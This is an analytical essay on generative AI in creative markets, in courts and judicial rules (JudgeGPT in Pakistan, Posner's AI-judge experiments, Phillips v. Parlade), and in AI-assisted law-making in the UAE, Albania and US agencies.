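*Intellectual Property and Creative Machines*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter by the economists de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel (2024), describes a market where people and machines both supply scripts, songs and novels, and the machines learn from what people have made. When creative work costs less to produce, smaller rewards are enough to encourage it. Audiences can also gain a great deal from having more works, because nobody can predict which ones will be good. Cheap digital recording, for example, let more musicians try, and some whom record labels would have rejected turned out to be excellent.

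The benefit is much smaller if machines produce predictably mediocre work, and so far books seem closer to this case. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books have made readers only modestly better off. An earlier version of their paper put the gain at 5 to 10 percent, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026). It found that the 200th-best new book in a category had improved, but it found no clear improvement in the top 100, the books most people read.

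The chapter also describes how machines could displace human creators. If enough buyers are content with machine-made work, fewer people can earn a living by creating. Buyers who prefer human work then have less to choose from, and fewer people try something strange that might turn out to be wonderful. The models could also get worse, because training on other models' output tends to degrade them.

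The chapter contains no formal model, but a simple calculation illustrates the pressure on human authors. Suppose a novel costs its author $5,000 in time, while a machine-made one costs $100 to produce and list. As long as machine-made novels earn more than $100 each, people have a reason to make more, and each new one takes some sales from the rest, until the typical machine-made novel earns about $100. A human novelist can then cover her costs only if her book earns about 50 times as much as a typical machine-made one.

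In the Amazon sample, novels with no AI text earned only about twice as much as those with a substantial amount. One possible reason is that AI novels cost far more than $100 once their sellers have paid for editing, covers and advertising. Another is that the sellers still make a large profit. If so, more sellers will enter the market and human writers' earnings will fall further. Many people write for reasons other than money, so human novels would not disappear even if they stopped making money.

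AI may also affect how hard people work on each piece. In an experiment with 219 professional and student artists who illustrated passages from novels, AI reduced the return on extra effort, and the quality of the pictures could fall. An artist who gets a decent picture in a minute may see little point in spending another three hours on it.

### Contracts for writers and actors

Creators have sought protection outside copyright law, beginning with their employment contracts. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America, the union of American screenwriters, won a contract under which AI cannot count as a writer. Studios may not force writers to use AI, and they must tell writers if any material they give them is AI-generated. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

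Under the contract, AI text also does not count as source material. Studios pay less for a rewrite or an adaptation than for an original script, so without this rule a studio could generate a poor draft and hire a writer to fix it at the lower rate.

The guild can take a studio to arbitration, but somebody has to notice the breach first. A writer who receives an outline so polished that she suspects AI wrote it may not want to accuse people who might hire her next year. A producer can also get ideas from a chatbot and present them as his own. The contract binds only the companies that signed it, so it doesn't protect self-published novelists.

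The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won its own terms later in 2023. Studios need an actor's consent to make and use a digital replica of her, and must pay for its use. Video game performers got similar protections in 2025 after another strike. These rules are easier to enforce, because an actor can recognise her own face or voice and the studio must be able to show her signed consent. The rules are weaker for invented performers who resemble nobody. Film studios that use them must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain, but may still go ahead.

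### Limits and labels on platforms

Since September 2023 Amazon has limited self-publishers to three new titles a day, or more than 1,000 a year. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a writer known as "Coral Hart" who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a year, which is about four a week and well below Amazon's limit.

Amazon also requires publishers to tell it about AI-generated content, according to Straight Arrow's *Majority of books in Amazon’s ‘Success’ self-help genre likely written by AI*. The rule does not ensure that buyers find out. Michael Fraiman, who studied the self-help books, accused the company of being unable or unwilling to catch sellers who break the rule.

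Deezer runs its detector on new tracks instead of relying on uploaders' honesty. It labels albums that contain AI-generated music and withholds royalties for fake plays. In July it announced that it would delete tracks linked to fraud or left unplayed for months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*). It has also promised that by the end of 2026 users will be able to hide AI music from their search results.

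This is probably the strongest of the platform safeguards, though a detector trained mostly on existing music generators may miss music from new ones. The labels also cover only fully AI-generated music, while 80 percent of people in Wendel's survey wanted them on AI-assisted music too. Using a single label for both would be of little use to listeners, because it would hide a difference they care about. In the same survey, 45 percent found it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master tracks, while 54 percent objected to a full track with little human involvement.

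Picture sites combine disclosure with other rules. Pixiv asks artists to flag AI images and uses software to catch false answers. The stock-image site also requires labels, and a signed release for images of people, which is harder to obtain for an AI-generated face. Artists who did not use AI lost less ground in pictures of people than in other categories. Goldberg and Lam think labels and legal requirements may help both human and AI images survive, though they could not test the effect of labels separately. Kim and colleagues suggest separate pages for human and AI pictures and limits on mass posting.

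### Certifying human work

A different approach is to label human work. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" logo. An author declares that a person wrote the book, apart from minor help such as spelling and grammar checks, and gets a licence to put the logo on the cover. Readers can look the book up in a public database.

The guild relies mainly on the author's word. It owns the trademark, so it can act against an author who lied, but only if it discovers the lie. An established novelist would risk her reputation by lying, while a seller with 21 pen names can drop one and carry on. Lying also becomes more profitable if readers begin to pay more for certified books.

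The guild could run every book through a detector, but it would wrongly flag some honest writers. Graphite tested three detectors on articles published before ChatGPT, which were almost certainly written by humans, and the detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4 and 1.8 percent. At those rates, they would flag about 140 to 180 of every 10,000 honest authors. The detector that Chakrabarty and colleagues used for novels reportedly makes far fewer false accusations, but *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) warns that accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced.

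That study also examines how readers voice suspicions of AI authorship in reviews of nonfiction books. An honest writer may therefore want the mark as a defence, and being able to show her drafts too would protect her better. Publishers face the same problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues recount that Hachette dropped the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 when outside analysis suggested that AI had written most of it.

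### A levy on AI output

Some people would accept the competition but make AI companies pay for it. In 2023 Martin Senftleben, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, proposed a levy on AI systems whose output can replace human work. Collecting societies, which already gather royalties for authors and musicians, would use the money to support human creators. One industry study, cited by Wendel, estimated that nearly 25 percent of creators' revenues would be at risk by 2028. Deezer, which took part in the study, has a stake in the subject, as does the rest of the industry.

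De Rassenfosse and colleagues discuss a related scheme, a compulsory licence under which AI developers would pay a share of their revenue for training on copyrighted works. Checking compliance would be fairly easy, since auditors would need to examine the accounts of a few large companies rather than millions of books. But no one would collect anything from people who run free models on their own computers. Dividing the money would be harder, because if it followed sales, successful authors would get most of it and a beginner who never found an audience would get almost nothing.

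A levy on AI companies' revenue would also do little to slow the growth in new books. Suppose a machine-made novel costs $100 to produce, and $20 of that goes to an AI company. If the company passes on a 10 percent levy, the novel costs $102. A flat listing fee for every new book, whoever wrote it, would have a much larger effect.

| Charge | Cost of a machine-made novel | Cost of a human novel | How much more the human novel must earn |
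|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $5,000 | 50 times |
| 10 percent levy on AI revenue | $102 | $5,000 | 49 times |
| $150 listing fee | $250 | $5,150 | 21 times |
| $400 listing fee | $500 | $5,400 | 11 times |

A big advantage of a listing fee is that nobody needs to determine who wrote the book. But it would also keep out a poet who expects to sell 30 copies. A platform that profits from a huge catalogue also has little reason to charge one.

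### The case for letting everyone in

People who welcome these tools object to keeping anyone out. Someone may have a good story but write poor English, or imagine melodies but not play an instrument. In the experiment with short stories, AI helped the least creative writers most. On the stock-image site, sales grew proportionally more in small markets for unusual subjects, where buyers previously had little choice. Authors who were already publishing before ChatGPT have also released more books while writing about as many without AI as before, according to Reimers and Waldfogel, so AI has mostly added to their output.

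Supporters also argue that directing a machine is authorship. People call a film the director's even if she never touched the camera, because she decided what the audience would see. Copyright law accepts a version of this argument when the user determines enough of the result. The argument is persuasive for a writer who spends months rejecting and reworking a system's drafts, but much less so for someone who asks for a romance novel and uploads what comes back. The finding that authors matter more than AI use in explaining readership gives the argument some support, although it could also mean that people with weaker prospects are more likely to use AI.

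Newcomers may benefit most from AI, because established artists have been slow to adopt it. Fewer than 0.5 percent of Pixiv's existing artists took it up. But new authors also need readers, and finding them has become harder. A first-time novelist who publishes on Amazon now competes with about three times as many new books each month as in 2022.

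## From 2023: generative AI in courts, and the rules for judges

People can avoid novels written by AI, but they have to obey a court ruling whoever wrote it. Judges began trying generative AI soon after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 Colin Birss, the English judge who had sided with Thaler over his DABUS application forms, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment and called it "jolly useful", according to Legal Cheek. He said he already knew the answer and could tell that the text was acceptable, and he took full responsibility for it.

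A year later the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked a chatbot whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* recounts that he found the reply helpful, though the point did not decide the case. Newsom went further than Birss by asking about a question that was still open, whereas Birss could check the text against what he knew.

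### What judges say they do

Both men volunteered this information. To find out what other judges do, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In December 2025 they emailed a questionnaire to 502 of the 1,738 active judges in the US federal courts they studied, which did not include the Supreme Court, and got 112 replies.

Of those who replied, 61.6 percent had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their work, but only 5.4 percent used one daily and 17 percent weekly. They mostly used AI for legal research, often through Westlaw, a legal database many already knew. Two judges said they used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and two said they used it to "make decisions".

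Two of the 110 judges who answered that question would correspond to about 30 judges nationwide, but because the estimate rests on only two judges, the true number could be anywhere from a handful to about a hundred. It could also be higher, since judges who let AI decide cases have a reason not to reply. Some judges with nothing to hide also gave unreliable answers. Fifteen reported using particular AI tools in their work, then said two questions later that they didn't use AI at work.

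Some judges told the researchers that they weren't sure whether their law clerks used AI, so a judge who doesn't use it may still sign an order first drafted with it. One judge described a clerk who, out of curiosity, asked an AI system for a memo on a question she had just researched herself, and found that 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake. About a fifth of the judges forbade AI in their chambers, and about a quarter had no official policy.

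The replies were split almost evenly between optimism and concern. One judge quoted by LawNext worried about students losing the ability to think and write for themselves, because "the undergraduate students of 2025 are the law clerks of 2030".

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and had about 2.26 million cases pending in 2024. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash worked with the country's judicial academy to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot for trial judges that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026). When a judge types a question, the software searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and gives the model the ten passages that match best. The model answers with footnotes so the judge can check the originals.

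About half of the country's trial judges (1,559) took part voluntarily. The researchers randomly assigned 1,197 of them to receive JudgeGPT and six lectures on how to use it, 180 to receive JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and 182 to a control group that received only the general course. Judges who attended the lectures on JudgeGPT sent about 212 more prompts than the control group, while those who had the tool but only the general course sent about 25 more.

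Because Pakistan publishes court statistics by district, not by judge, the researchers compared districts where many judges had received the tool and the lectures in early 2024 with districts where few had. They estimate that when a fifth of a district's judges had both, its courts resolved 6.3 percent more cases, or about 1,848 more a year. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases did not rise. On these figures, each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saved the courts about $38.50 in judges' salaries.

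The effect seems too large for the amount of use. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole 6.3 percent increase, each of them must have resolved nearly a third more cases. Yet judges who attended the lectures sent only about five prompts a week on average, and a typical judge in the study decided about 26 cases a week. Perhaps a few heavy users did most of the extra work, or the lectures taught judges something useful besides how to use the tool. The comparison of districts is also weaker evidence than the random assignment of judges, because a district's share of judges with the tool probably depended partly on how many had volunteered. So far the statistics cover only one year after the first judges got the tool.

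It is also too early to say whether the extra decisions were good. Higher courts take years to overturn a ruling, and the appeal rate only shows how often losing parties objected. The researchers had a GPT model compare, blind, opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. It chose the later opinion about 59 percent of the time for judges who had the tool and the lectures, and 42 percent for the control group. A GPT model might be biased toward prose that another GPT model helped to write, but two Pakistani lawyers who also judged a sample of the pairs blind agreed with the model almost as often as they agreed with each other.

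The chat logs are more revealing than the judges' own reports because they record what judges did. In nearly 60 percent of prompts, judges wanted information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, they had apparently settled on a conclusion and wanted help wording it. In another fifth, they asked the tool to work out the right decision, supply the reasoning, or write an order with little guidance.

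Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not treat JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That is fair for most of the prompts, but a fifth were the kind of use that critics fear most. That is a large share, especially as Pakistan's Supreme Court had told judges to verify the tool's references and keep human oversight. The published categories do not show how often the judge adopted the answer.

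### A machine that follows the law too well

The harm this does depends on how well AI decides cases. The law professor Eric Posner and his co-author Shivam Saran tested AI systems on cases that researchers had already given to real judges.

In the first experiment, described in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2025), GPT-4o decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided earlier. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court had either followed precedent (earlier rulings on the same question) or departed from it. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the opposite was true of the judges. Posner and Saran rewrote their prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, with little success.

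They then gave GPT-5 a problem that 61 federal judges had faced in an earlier study. The question was which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute, as when drivers from one state collide in another. GPT-5 reportedly reached the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time. Some versions gave the judges a fixed rule, and others a flexible standard that leaves more room for judgment. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the fixed rule, though the difference may have been due to chance. They still made mistakes that GPT-5 did not.

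These results seriously weaken the argument that machines lack the ability to judge, at least when a case has a correct answer. But Posner and Saran do not conclude that machines should replace judges. In the war crimes experiment, GPT-4o decided the case much as a group of law students had, and most people would not consider students qualified to be judges. They write that whether following the law more closely makes someone a better judge may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about law that have stumped scholars for centuries.

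Suppose a tenant files her claim a day late because she was in hospital. A formalist, who thinks judges should apply the rules as written, would dismiss it. A judge who also cares about fairness may look for a way to hear it, and many people would prefer that judge in this case. But a judge who bends a rule for a tenant he pities may also bend it for a landlord he likes, and a landlord he dislikes has no way to show that this happened.

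In a lecture in April 2026, Posner gave three reasons for doubting that AI will replace judges. An AI system can produce plausible legal reasons, but these may not be what led it to its decision. Courts also work within a complicated structure of hierarchies and political pressures that would be hard to reproduce. And AI systems learn from published opinions, which give the "official story" of how judges decide but leave out much of what influences them.

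The first reason applies to people too, as Huq argued about officials. A judge swayed by sympathy would be unlikely to say so in her ruling. The third reason can even support using the machine, because the official story is what courts promise the public, and someone who loses a case might reasonably want a judge that follows it. Posner's second reason is stronger when combined with D'Amato's old worry that a program that only repeats earlier decisions cannot develop the law.

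For cases so close that they could go either way, where a machine's greater accuracy is no help, Posner wants "a human to flip the coin" so that people can argue about the result, the University of Chicago Law School reported. This is an argument from legitimacy, but it makes a smaller claim than Weizenbaum's. Posner argues that people can hold a human judge to account for a choice that the law did not dictate.

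### Rules that keep the decision with a person

Courts and international bodies have mostly agreed with Posner that a person should decide. In December 2025 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, launched nonbinding guidelines with 15 principles for AI in courts, HackerNoon reported. They cover AI tools from design to everyday use. In a 2024 UNESCO survey, 44 percent of people working in justice systems had used AI tools in their work, but only 9 percent had received any training or information about AI. Margaret Satterthwaite, a UN expert on the independence of judges, goes further than most guidelines and argues that the right to an independent tribunal includes a right to a human judge.

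The Gujarat High Court, which supervises the lower courts in that Indian state, issued a binding policy in April 2026. The policy forbids using AI to weigh evidence, interpret facts, decide on bail or sentences, or draft judgments and orders, according to Hindustan Times' *Gujarat HC bars AI use for adjudication, verdicts*. Judges may use AI to find precedents and to improve the language and structure of their drafts, as long as the legal reasoning remains their own. Any breach counts as misconduct. Two months earlier, India's Supreme Court had objected to a trial court's order that cited fake AI-generated judgments, and said a decision based on such material was more than an ordinary error.

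Quebec's courts adopted joint guidelines in September 2026, after the newspaper La Presse reported in March that a Quebec decision cited cases that did not exist. According to Global News, judges may not use AI to assess evidence, decide a dispute or formulate the reasons for a decision, but they may use it to correct, rephrase or translate what they have already written.

The English judiciary was more welcoming the next month in Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Birss, by then the lead judge for AI, issued it shortly before he was due to become Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. Under the statement, AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case or displace judicial reasoning", and a judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work. A steering group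 oversees all new tools and pilots. English judges have tried AI for transcribing hearings and analysing documents. Some also use it to suggest which details to remove from a finished judgment to anonymise it for publication, as Birss explained in New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026).

The EU's AI Act regulates the tools and leaves judges' conduct mostly to national law. It lists systems as high-risk if courts use them to help research and interpret facts and law, or to help apply the law to a particular case. These systems will need the human oversight described earlier, but not before December 2027. Purely administrative uses, such as anonymising judgments, are not on the list. The Act's preamble says that a human must make the final decision, but its binding articles contain no such rule for courts.

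### Who writes the reasons?

Under all these rules, a machine should not decide the case. They differ most on whether it may help write the reasons. Suppose a judge has heard the tenant's claim and must now write her ruling. She could write it herself and have an AI tool correct the wording, give the tool her notes and ask for a full set of reasons, or have it read the file and propose a ruling, which she would then check. The table shows how each set of rules would probably apply to each option. For Europe it covers only the AI Act, and national rules may be stricter.

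| What the judge asks the tool to do | Gujarat | Quebec | England | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the wording of reasons she has written | Allowed | Allowed in principle | Allowed if she checks the result | Allowed, probably with no extra duties |
| Turn her notes into full reasons | Probably barred | Barred | Arguably allowed if she checks the result | Allowed, probably as a high-risk use |
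| Read the file and propose a ruling | Barred | Barred | Probably barred | Allowed as a high-risk use |

Quebec's guidelines allow judges in principle to polish their reasons with AI, but under the same guidelines they should not give AI tools draft judgments or notes about ongoing cases. The courts have not yet approved a secure tool of their own, and until they do, judges have hardly any permitted way to use AI for this purpose.

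The English wording leaves the most room for argument. A judge who has decided a case for the tenant and listed her reasons in six lines could say that a tool that expands them into six pages replaces none of her reasoning. Birss could defend his own use of ChatGPT in 2023 the same way, because he knew what the passage should say before he asked for it. In Gujarat or Quebec today, using ChatGPT to write that passage would probably break the rules.

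The case for the stricter rule is that judges often find out whether their reasons hold up by writing them down. A judge may feel sure that the tenant should win, then discover while writing that she can't explain away the signed inventory the landlord produced. Software that writes fluently for either side will produce a convincing draft anyway, and she may never notice the problem. The draft may also contain arguments that weren't in her notes, and after reading them she could easily believe they were her own.

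Judges have let clerks write first drafts for generations, and few people think this makes the clerk the judge. However, a clerk can object to a weak argument and tell the judge which parts she found difficult. She also learns to judge by doing the work. An AI system can list objections if asked, but a judge in a hurry may not ask.

Banning AI drafts would also have a downside for courts like those in Pakistan. About a fifth of JudgeGPT prompts came from judges who had apparently reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text, and this help may account for much of the time saved. The English compromise seems reasonable for a routine ruling on an unpaid bill. It is harder to defend where the reasons matter most, such as in a decision to take a child from her parents, because a judge can approve a good explanation without having worked through it.

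### The judge who could not be sued

All these rules are hard to enforce, because a finished ruling rarely shows how the judge wrote it. In India and Quebec, references to cases that did not exist led people to suspect AI use. As tools get better at citing real cases, that clue will disappear, and a judge who delegates everything to AI will be harder to catch.

In an American lawsuit, T. Matthew Phillips accused a judge of relying on AI. In August 2023 the Nevada judge Mari Parlade had rejected five motions that he filed in his divorce case, calling them frivolous because they lacked a heading that the local rules required, "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". According to Yona, in *No Can Sue*, Phillips said that his motions did contain the heading, but not in capital letters. He concluded that Parlade had let an AI system review the motions, that it had missed the heading, and that she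 had not checked.

This is weak evidence, because a hurried clerk or an ordinary text search could have produced the same mistake. Berman (2026), a lawyer, notes in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* that nothing in the federal court's decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI at all.

Phillips sued her in federal court for violating his right to a fair tribunal. American judges have absolute immunity from such lawsuits for their judicial acts, even if they acted maliciously or exceeded their authority, because a losing party should appeal rather than sue the judge. They lose this immunity only if the act was not judicial or if they clearly had no jurisdiction at all. Phillips argued that both exceptions applied, because a judge who hands over the whole decision has not judged anything.

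On 12 August 2026 the federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade*. To decide whether an act is judicial, courts ask whether it is a normal function of a judge, happened in the judge's chambers and concerned a case before the judge, and whether the dispute arose from dealing with the judge in her official role. Issuing a ruling in a pending case plainly meets this test. Phillips also cited no authority for the idea that using AI takes away a judge's jurisdiction.

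The test depends only on the kind of act, not on how the judge reached the result. A judge who tossed a coin would presumably pass it too. The ruling therefore gives AI no special status, but it means that someone who suspects a judge of delegating a decision entirely to AI can't find out by suing for damages.

Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI, whether a judge may lawfully delegate a ruling to it, or whether a ruling written entirely by a machine would be valid. Law professor Eugene Volokh, who found the decision, pointed out that litigants can still appeal, seek other legal remedies or file a disciplinary complaint, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*.

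An appeal is useful for correcting a mistake like the one Phillips alleged, but it is poorly suited to detecting whether a judge delegated a ruling to a machine. The appeals court mainly asks whether the ruling was right, so it can uphold a correct ruling or overturn a wrong one on the usual grounds without finding out who or what wrote it.

Discipline fits the complaint better because it concerns what the judge did, and Gujarat's policy explicitly provides for it. But the person who complains would need evidence, and a judge's notes and discussions with her clerks are normally confidential. Courts could make evidence easier to get by providing their own AI tools and keeping records of their use. Researchers could tell requests for information from requests for a decision in the JudgeGPT logs, so an inspector could use similar records to find judges who regularly ask for whole rulings. The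 inspector could do this without publishing anyone's private thoughts about a case. Judges might well regard even that as a threat to their independence, and a judge could avoid it by using a chatbot on her own phone.

### Letting the machine decide

Some senior judges think that machines will eventually decide cases openly. Geoffrey Vos, whom Birss was due to replace as Master of the Rolls, expects people to accept AI decisions eventually, Legal Cheek reported. If he is right, the argument from legitimacy is weaker, because it depends partly on whether people accept the machine's authority. But someone might choose an automated ruling now over a hearing in two years without considering the machine a proper judge. In England and Wales, more than 79,600 criminal cases were waiting at the end of 2025, and the government thinks the number could reach 100,000 by 2028.

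The Bulgarian report *AI искове, AI съдия* describes a narrower suggestion that Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, made in November 2026. He said that people using AI to write claims were already flooding the courts with cases, and that the courts might need AI to deal with them. He thought automated decisions might become acceptable in civil disputes over small sums, especially if both sides agreed.

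He also warned that as AI becomes more reliable, people will accept its answers more readily, until human review, the usual safeguard, is only a rubber stamp. If judges stop researching, analysing and writing, they will gradually lose the ability to tell when an answer is wrong.

His suggestion is compatible with his warning. If a reviewer will approve nearly everything, a small claim may be safer with an openly automated ruling and a right of appeal to a judge who starts afresh. The tenant would then know that no person had considered her case yet, and a judge with fewer files could read hers properly. That only works if appealing is cheap and she understands that she can appeal. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the same court, rejects any such arrangement. He accepts that AI is useful for summarising large amounts of material but thinks it should never displace human judging, according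 to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*.

Posner expects automated decisions to spread first in arbitration, where the parties agree to have a private decision-maker settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association, which administers arbitrations, has developed an AI-driven platform. Such systems could make decisions much faster and cheaper, and those gains will be easy to measure. But neither those gains nor the parties' willingness to use a system would show that its decisions are good.

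Suppose a supplier claims $20,000 from a builder and has a 60 percent chance of winning before a human arbitrator, which would cost each side $8,000 in fees and lawyers. On average, the supplier would gain $4,000 and the builder would lose $20,000. With an automated system that costs each side $500 and is no better than a coin toss, the supplier would gain $9,500 on average and the builder would lose $10,500. Both would be much better off, so it would be sensible for them to agree to the automated system even though they know it ignores the merits of the dispute.

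GPT-5's performance in the choice-of-law experiment gives some reason to expect that software that reads the documents would do better than a coin toss. A proper test would have human arbitrators decide the same cases without seeing the software's answers, and would then examine the disagreements. The AI Act classifies tools that help decide such private disputes as high-risk too, if the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

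Two companies that choose an automated arbitrator after a dispute has arisen know what they are giving up. Consent means much less when a tenant signs a landlord's standard lease that requires one. The tenant would also have little chance of correcting a bad decision, because American courts can overturn an arbitrator's award only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or exceeding the powers given by the contract. An ordinary legal mistake is usually not enough.

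## From 2025: laws drafted with AI, and the dispute over legal personality

A law written by AI binds everyone, unlike an automated arbitrator's decision, which binds only the parties to a case. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance written by ChatGPT. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had used a 49-word prompt to request a rule that would stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. He told his colleagues about ChatGPT's role only after the ordinance took effect, because he thought they would otherwise have refused to vote on it. The secrecy probably did little harm, since the text was short and anyone could judge whether it was fair. Governments have since announced much larger plans for drafting laws with AI.

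### The Emirates' plan

On 14 April 2025 the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to bring AI into law-making. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said the office's system would connect all federal and local laws with court rulings, official procedures and public services, according to the Dubai Media Office. The system would also track the laws' daily effects and regularly suggest changes. If courts kept hearing the same dispute about tenants' deposits, for example, it might suggest a clearer clause.

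The UAE government expects to cut the time it takes to research, draft, evaluate and enact a law by up to 70 percent, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem*. The Cabinet announced that figure with the plan, so it is a target, not a result.

People still approve the laws. The Cabinet drafts a federal bill, the Federal National Council discusses it, the rulers of the seven emirates approve it and the president signs it. But the Council can only advise, so no elected body can refuse a suggestion that the Cabinet and the rulers like.

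In a white paper presented at Davos in January 2026, the UAE government envisioned laws that would no longer be static documents. A lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* expects businesses to face more frequent rule changes if that happens. This would help when a rule is wrong and slow to be fixed, as in Colorado, which took about two years to correct its Medicaid error. But people would also have less time to learn a rule before it changed again.

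### Albania's minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the Albanian government's online services portal. The state's information agency, AKSHI, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would become a minister and make public tenders "100% incorruptible".

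Rama argued for it by saying that technology has no friends and does not fear reprisals, while Albania is a country of cousins, where fair dealing is hard. This is a serious argument in a small country with a corruption problem. But an official who wants a particular company to win can write the tender so that only that company qualifies, and software that applied the criteria correctly would then pick it.

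Diella never legally became a minister. It was not among the 16 members of the cabinet that the president approved on 15 September. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that the decree made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". When he presented Diella to parliament three days later, opposition members banged on their desks and the speaker stopped the debate after 25 minutes.

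Thirty-nine opposition members asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of the decrees that mentioned Diella. The court refused on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) summarises these reasons, which were mostly procedural. The decrees concerned one person, the prime minister, and laid down no general rule that the court could review. The members also lacked standing to bring a dispute over how the branches of government share power.

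Yet the court affirmed many of the principles the opposition had feared losing. It described Diella as a data-processing platform that has no legal personality and cannot act independently. It said that AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, and that officials remain responsible for how software is used to exercise the powers the law gives them. Agencies must also provide human oversight and be able to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with it.

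One judge agreed with the result but thought the court should have stopped at its first procedural point, so a later court might give its wider remarks less weight. Two other judges would have struck down the provisions, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

The ruling settles who is responsible in principle, but a losing bidder needs to know which official to challenge. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that in September 2026 a digital expert in Tirana described Diella as a standard electronic service with a face and said a named person should answer for its decisions. By then officials had only just drafted the technical specifications for its work on tenders.

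Prosecutors had meanwhile accused senior AKSHI officials of rigging other tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They have charged the agency's director and deputy director, and the investigation continues. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) notes that Diella's development was not among the suspect contracts. The case still weakens Rama's argument, because even software with no relatives to favor depends on the people who build and run it.

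Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the government used for Diella, has sued for €1 million. She says she agreed to appear as an assistant on the services portal, not as a minister. A court refused to order Diella's immediate suspension but let Bisha's case go ahead, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026).

In November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, for particular parts of the procurement process. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he also said that anyone with doubts would be able to check the process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning". This manual check is probably the most useful safeguard so far, if the records show why a bid lost and reach the losing bidders in time to appeal.

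### Half of all federal rules

American agencies have used language models mainly to find rules to remove. In April 2025 *Wired* reported that a university student working for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, was using AI to review the housing department's regulations. The software compared the rules with the statutes they were based on and marked text that seemed to go further than the law required. Staff then received a spreadsheet of proposed cuts and had to justify any objection.

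In July *The Washington Post* described a DOGE presentation that proposed using a similar tool on about 200,000 federal rules and abolishing half of them by January 2026. According to the presentation, the tool had already made decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks. A housing department employee told the newspaper that the tool had misread the law several times and marked correct wording as wrong. The White House said it had not approved any single plan. By the end of January 2026, far fewer than half of the rules had been abolished.

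The transport department wants AI to write rules as well. *ProPublica* reported in January 2026 that officials planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini and had already used it to draft an unpublished aviation rule. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, reportedly said at a meeting that "we want good enough". That standard is worrying for rules on aircraft safety, though tolerable for a rule on which form an airline should use.

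An agency head, or an official acting for her, still has to sign. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, agencies must usually take public comments before repealing a rule, as they must before making one, and respond to the important ones. A court can strike down a change if the agency gives no reasoned explanation for it. These duties are a stronger check than a signature because they let outsiders look for mistakes. But in April 2025 the president told agencies to skip the comment stage where they could when repealing rules they considered unlawful. A tool that wrongly marks a rule as going beyond its statute would put it in that group.

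### How a draft carries authority

The housing department's spreadsheet shows how a proposal can influence a decision before anyone approves it. Employees had to write an argument only when they disagreed with a cut, perhaps for hundreds of rows. The same software would have had much less influence if the department had asked staff to justify each cut instead.

Default wording can also change what people think. In an experiment that Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published in 2023, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favoured one side, and their texts leaned towards that side, as did their answers to a later survey. Legislators and their staff have firmer views on most bills than these participants had on social media, but few have firm views on a bill's detailed definitions.

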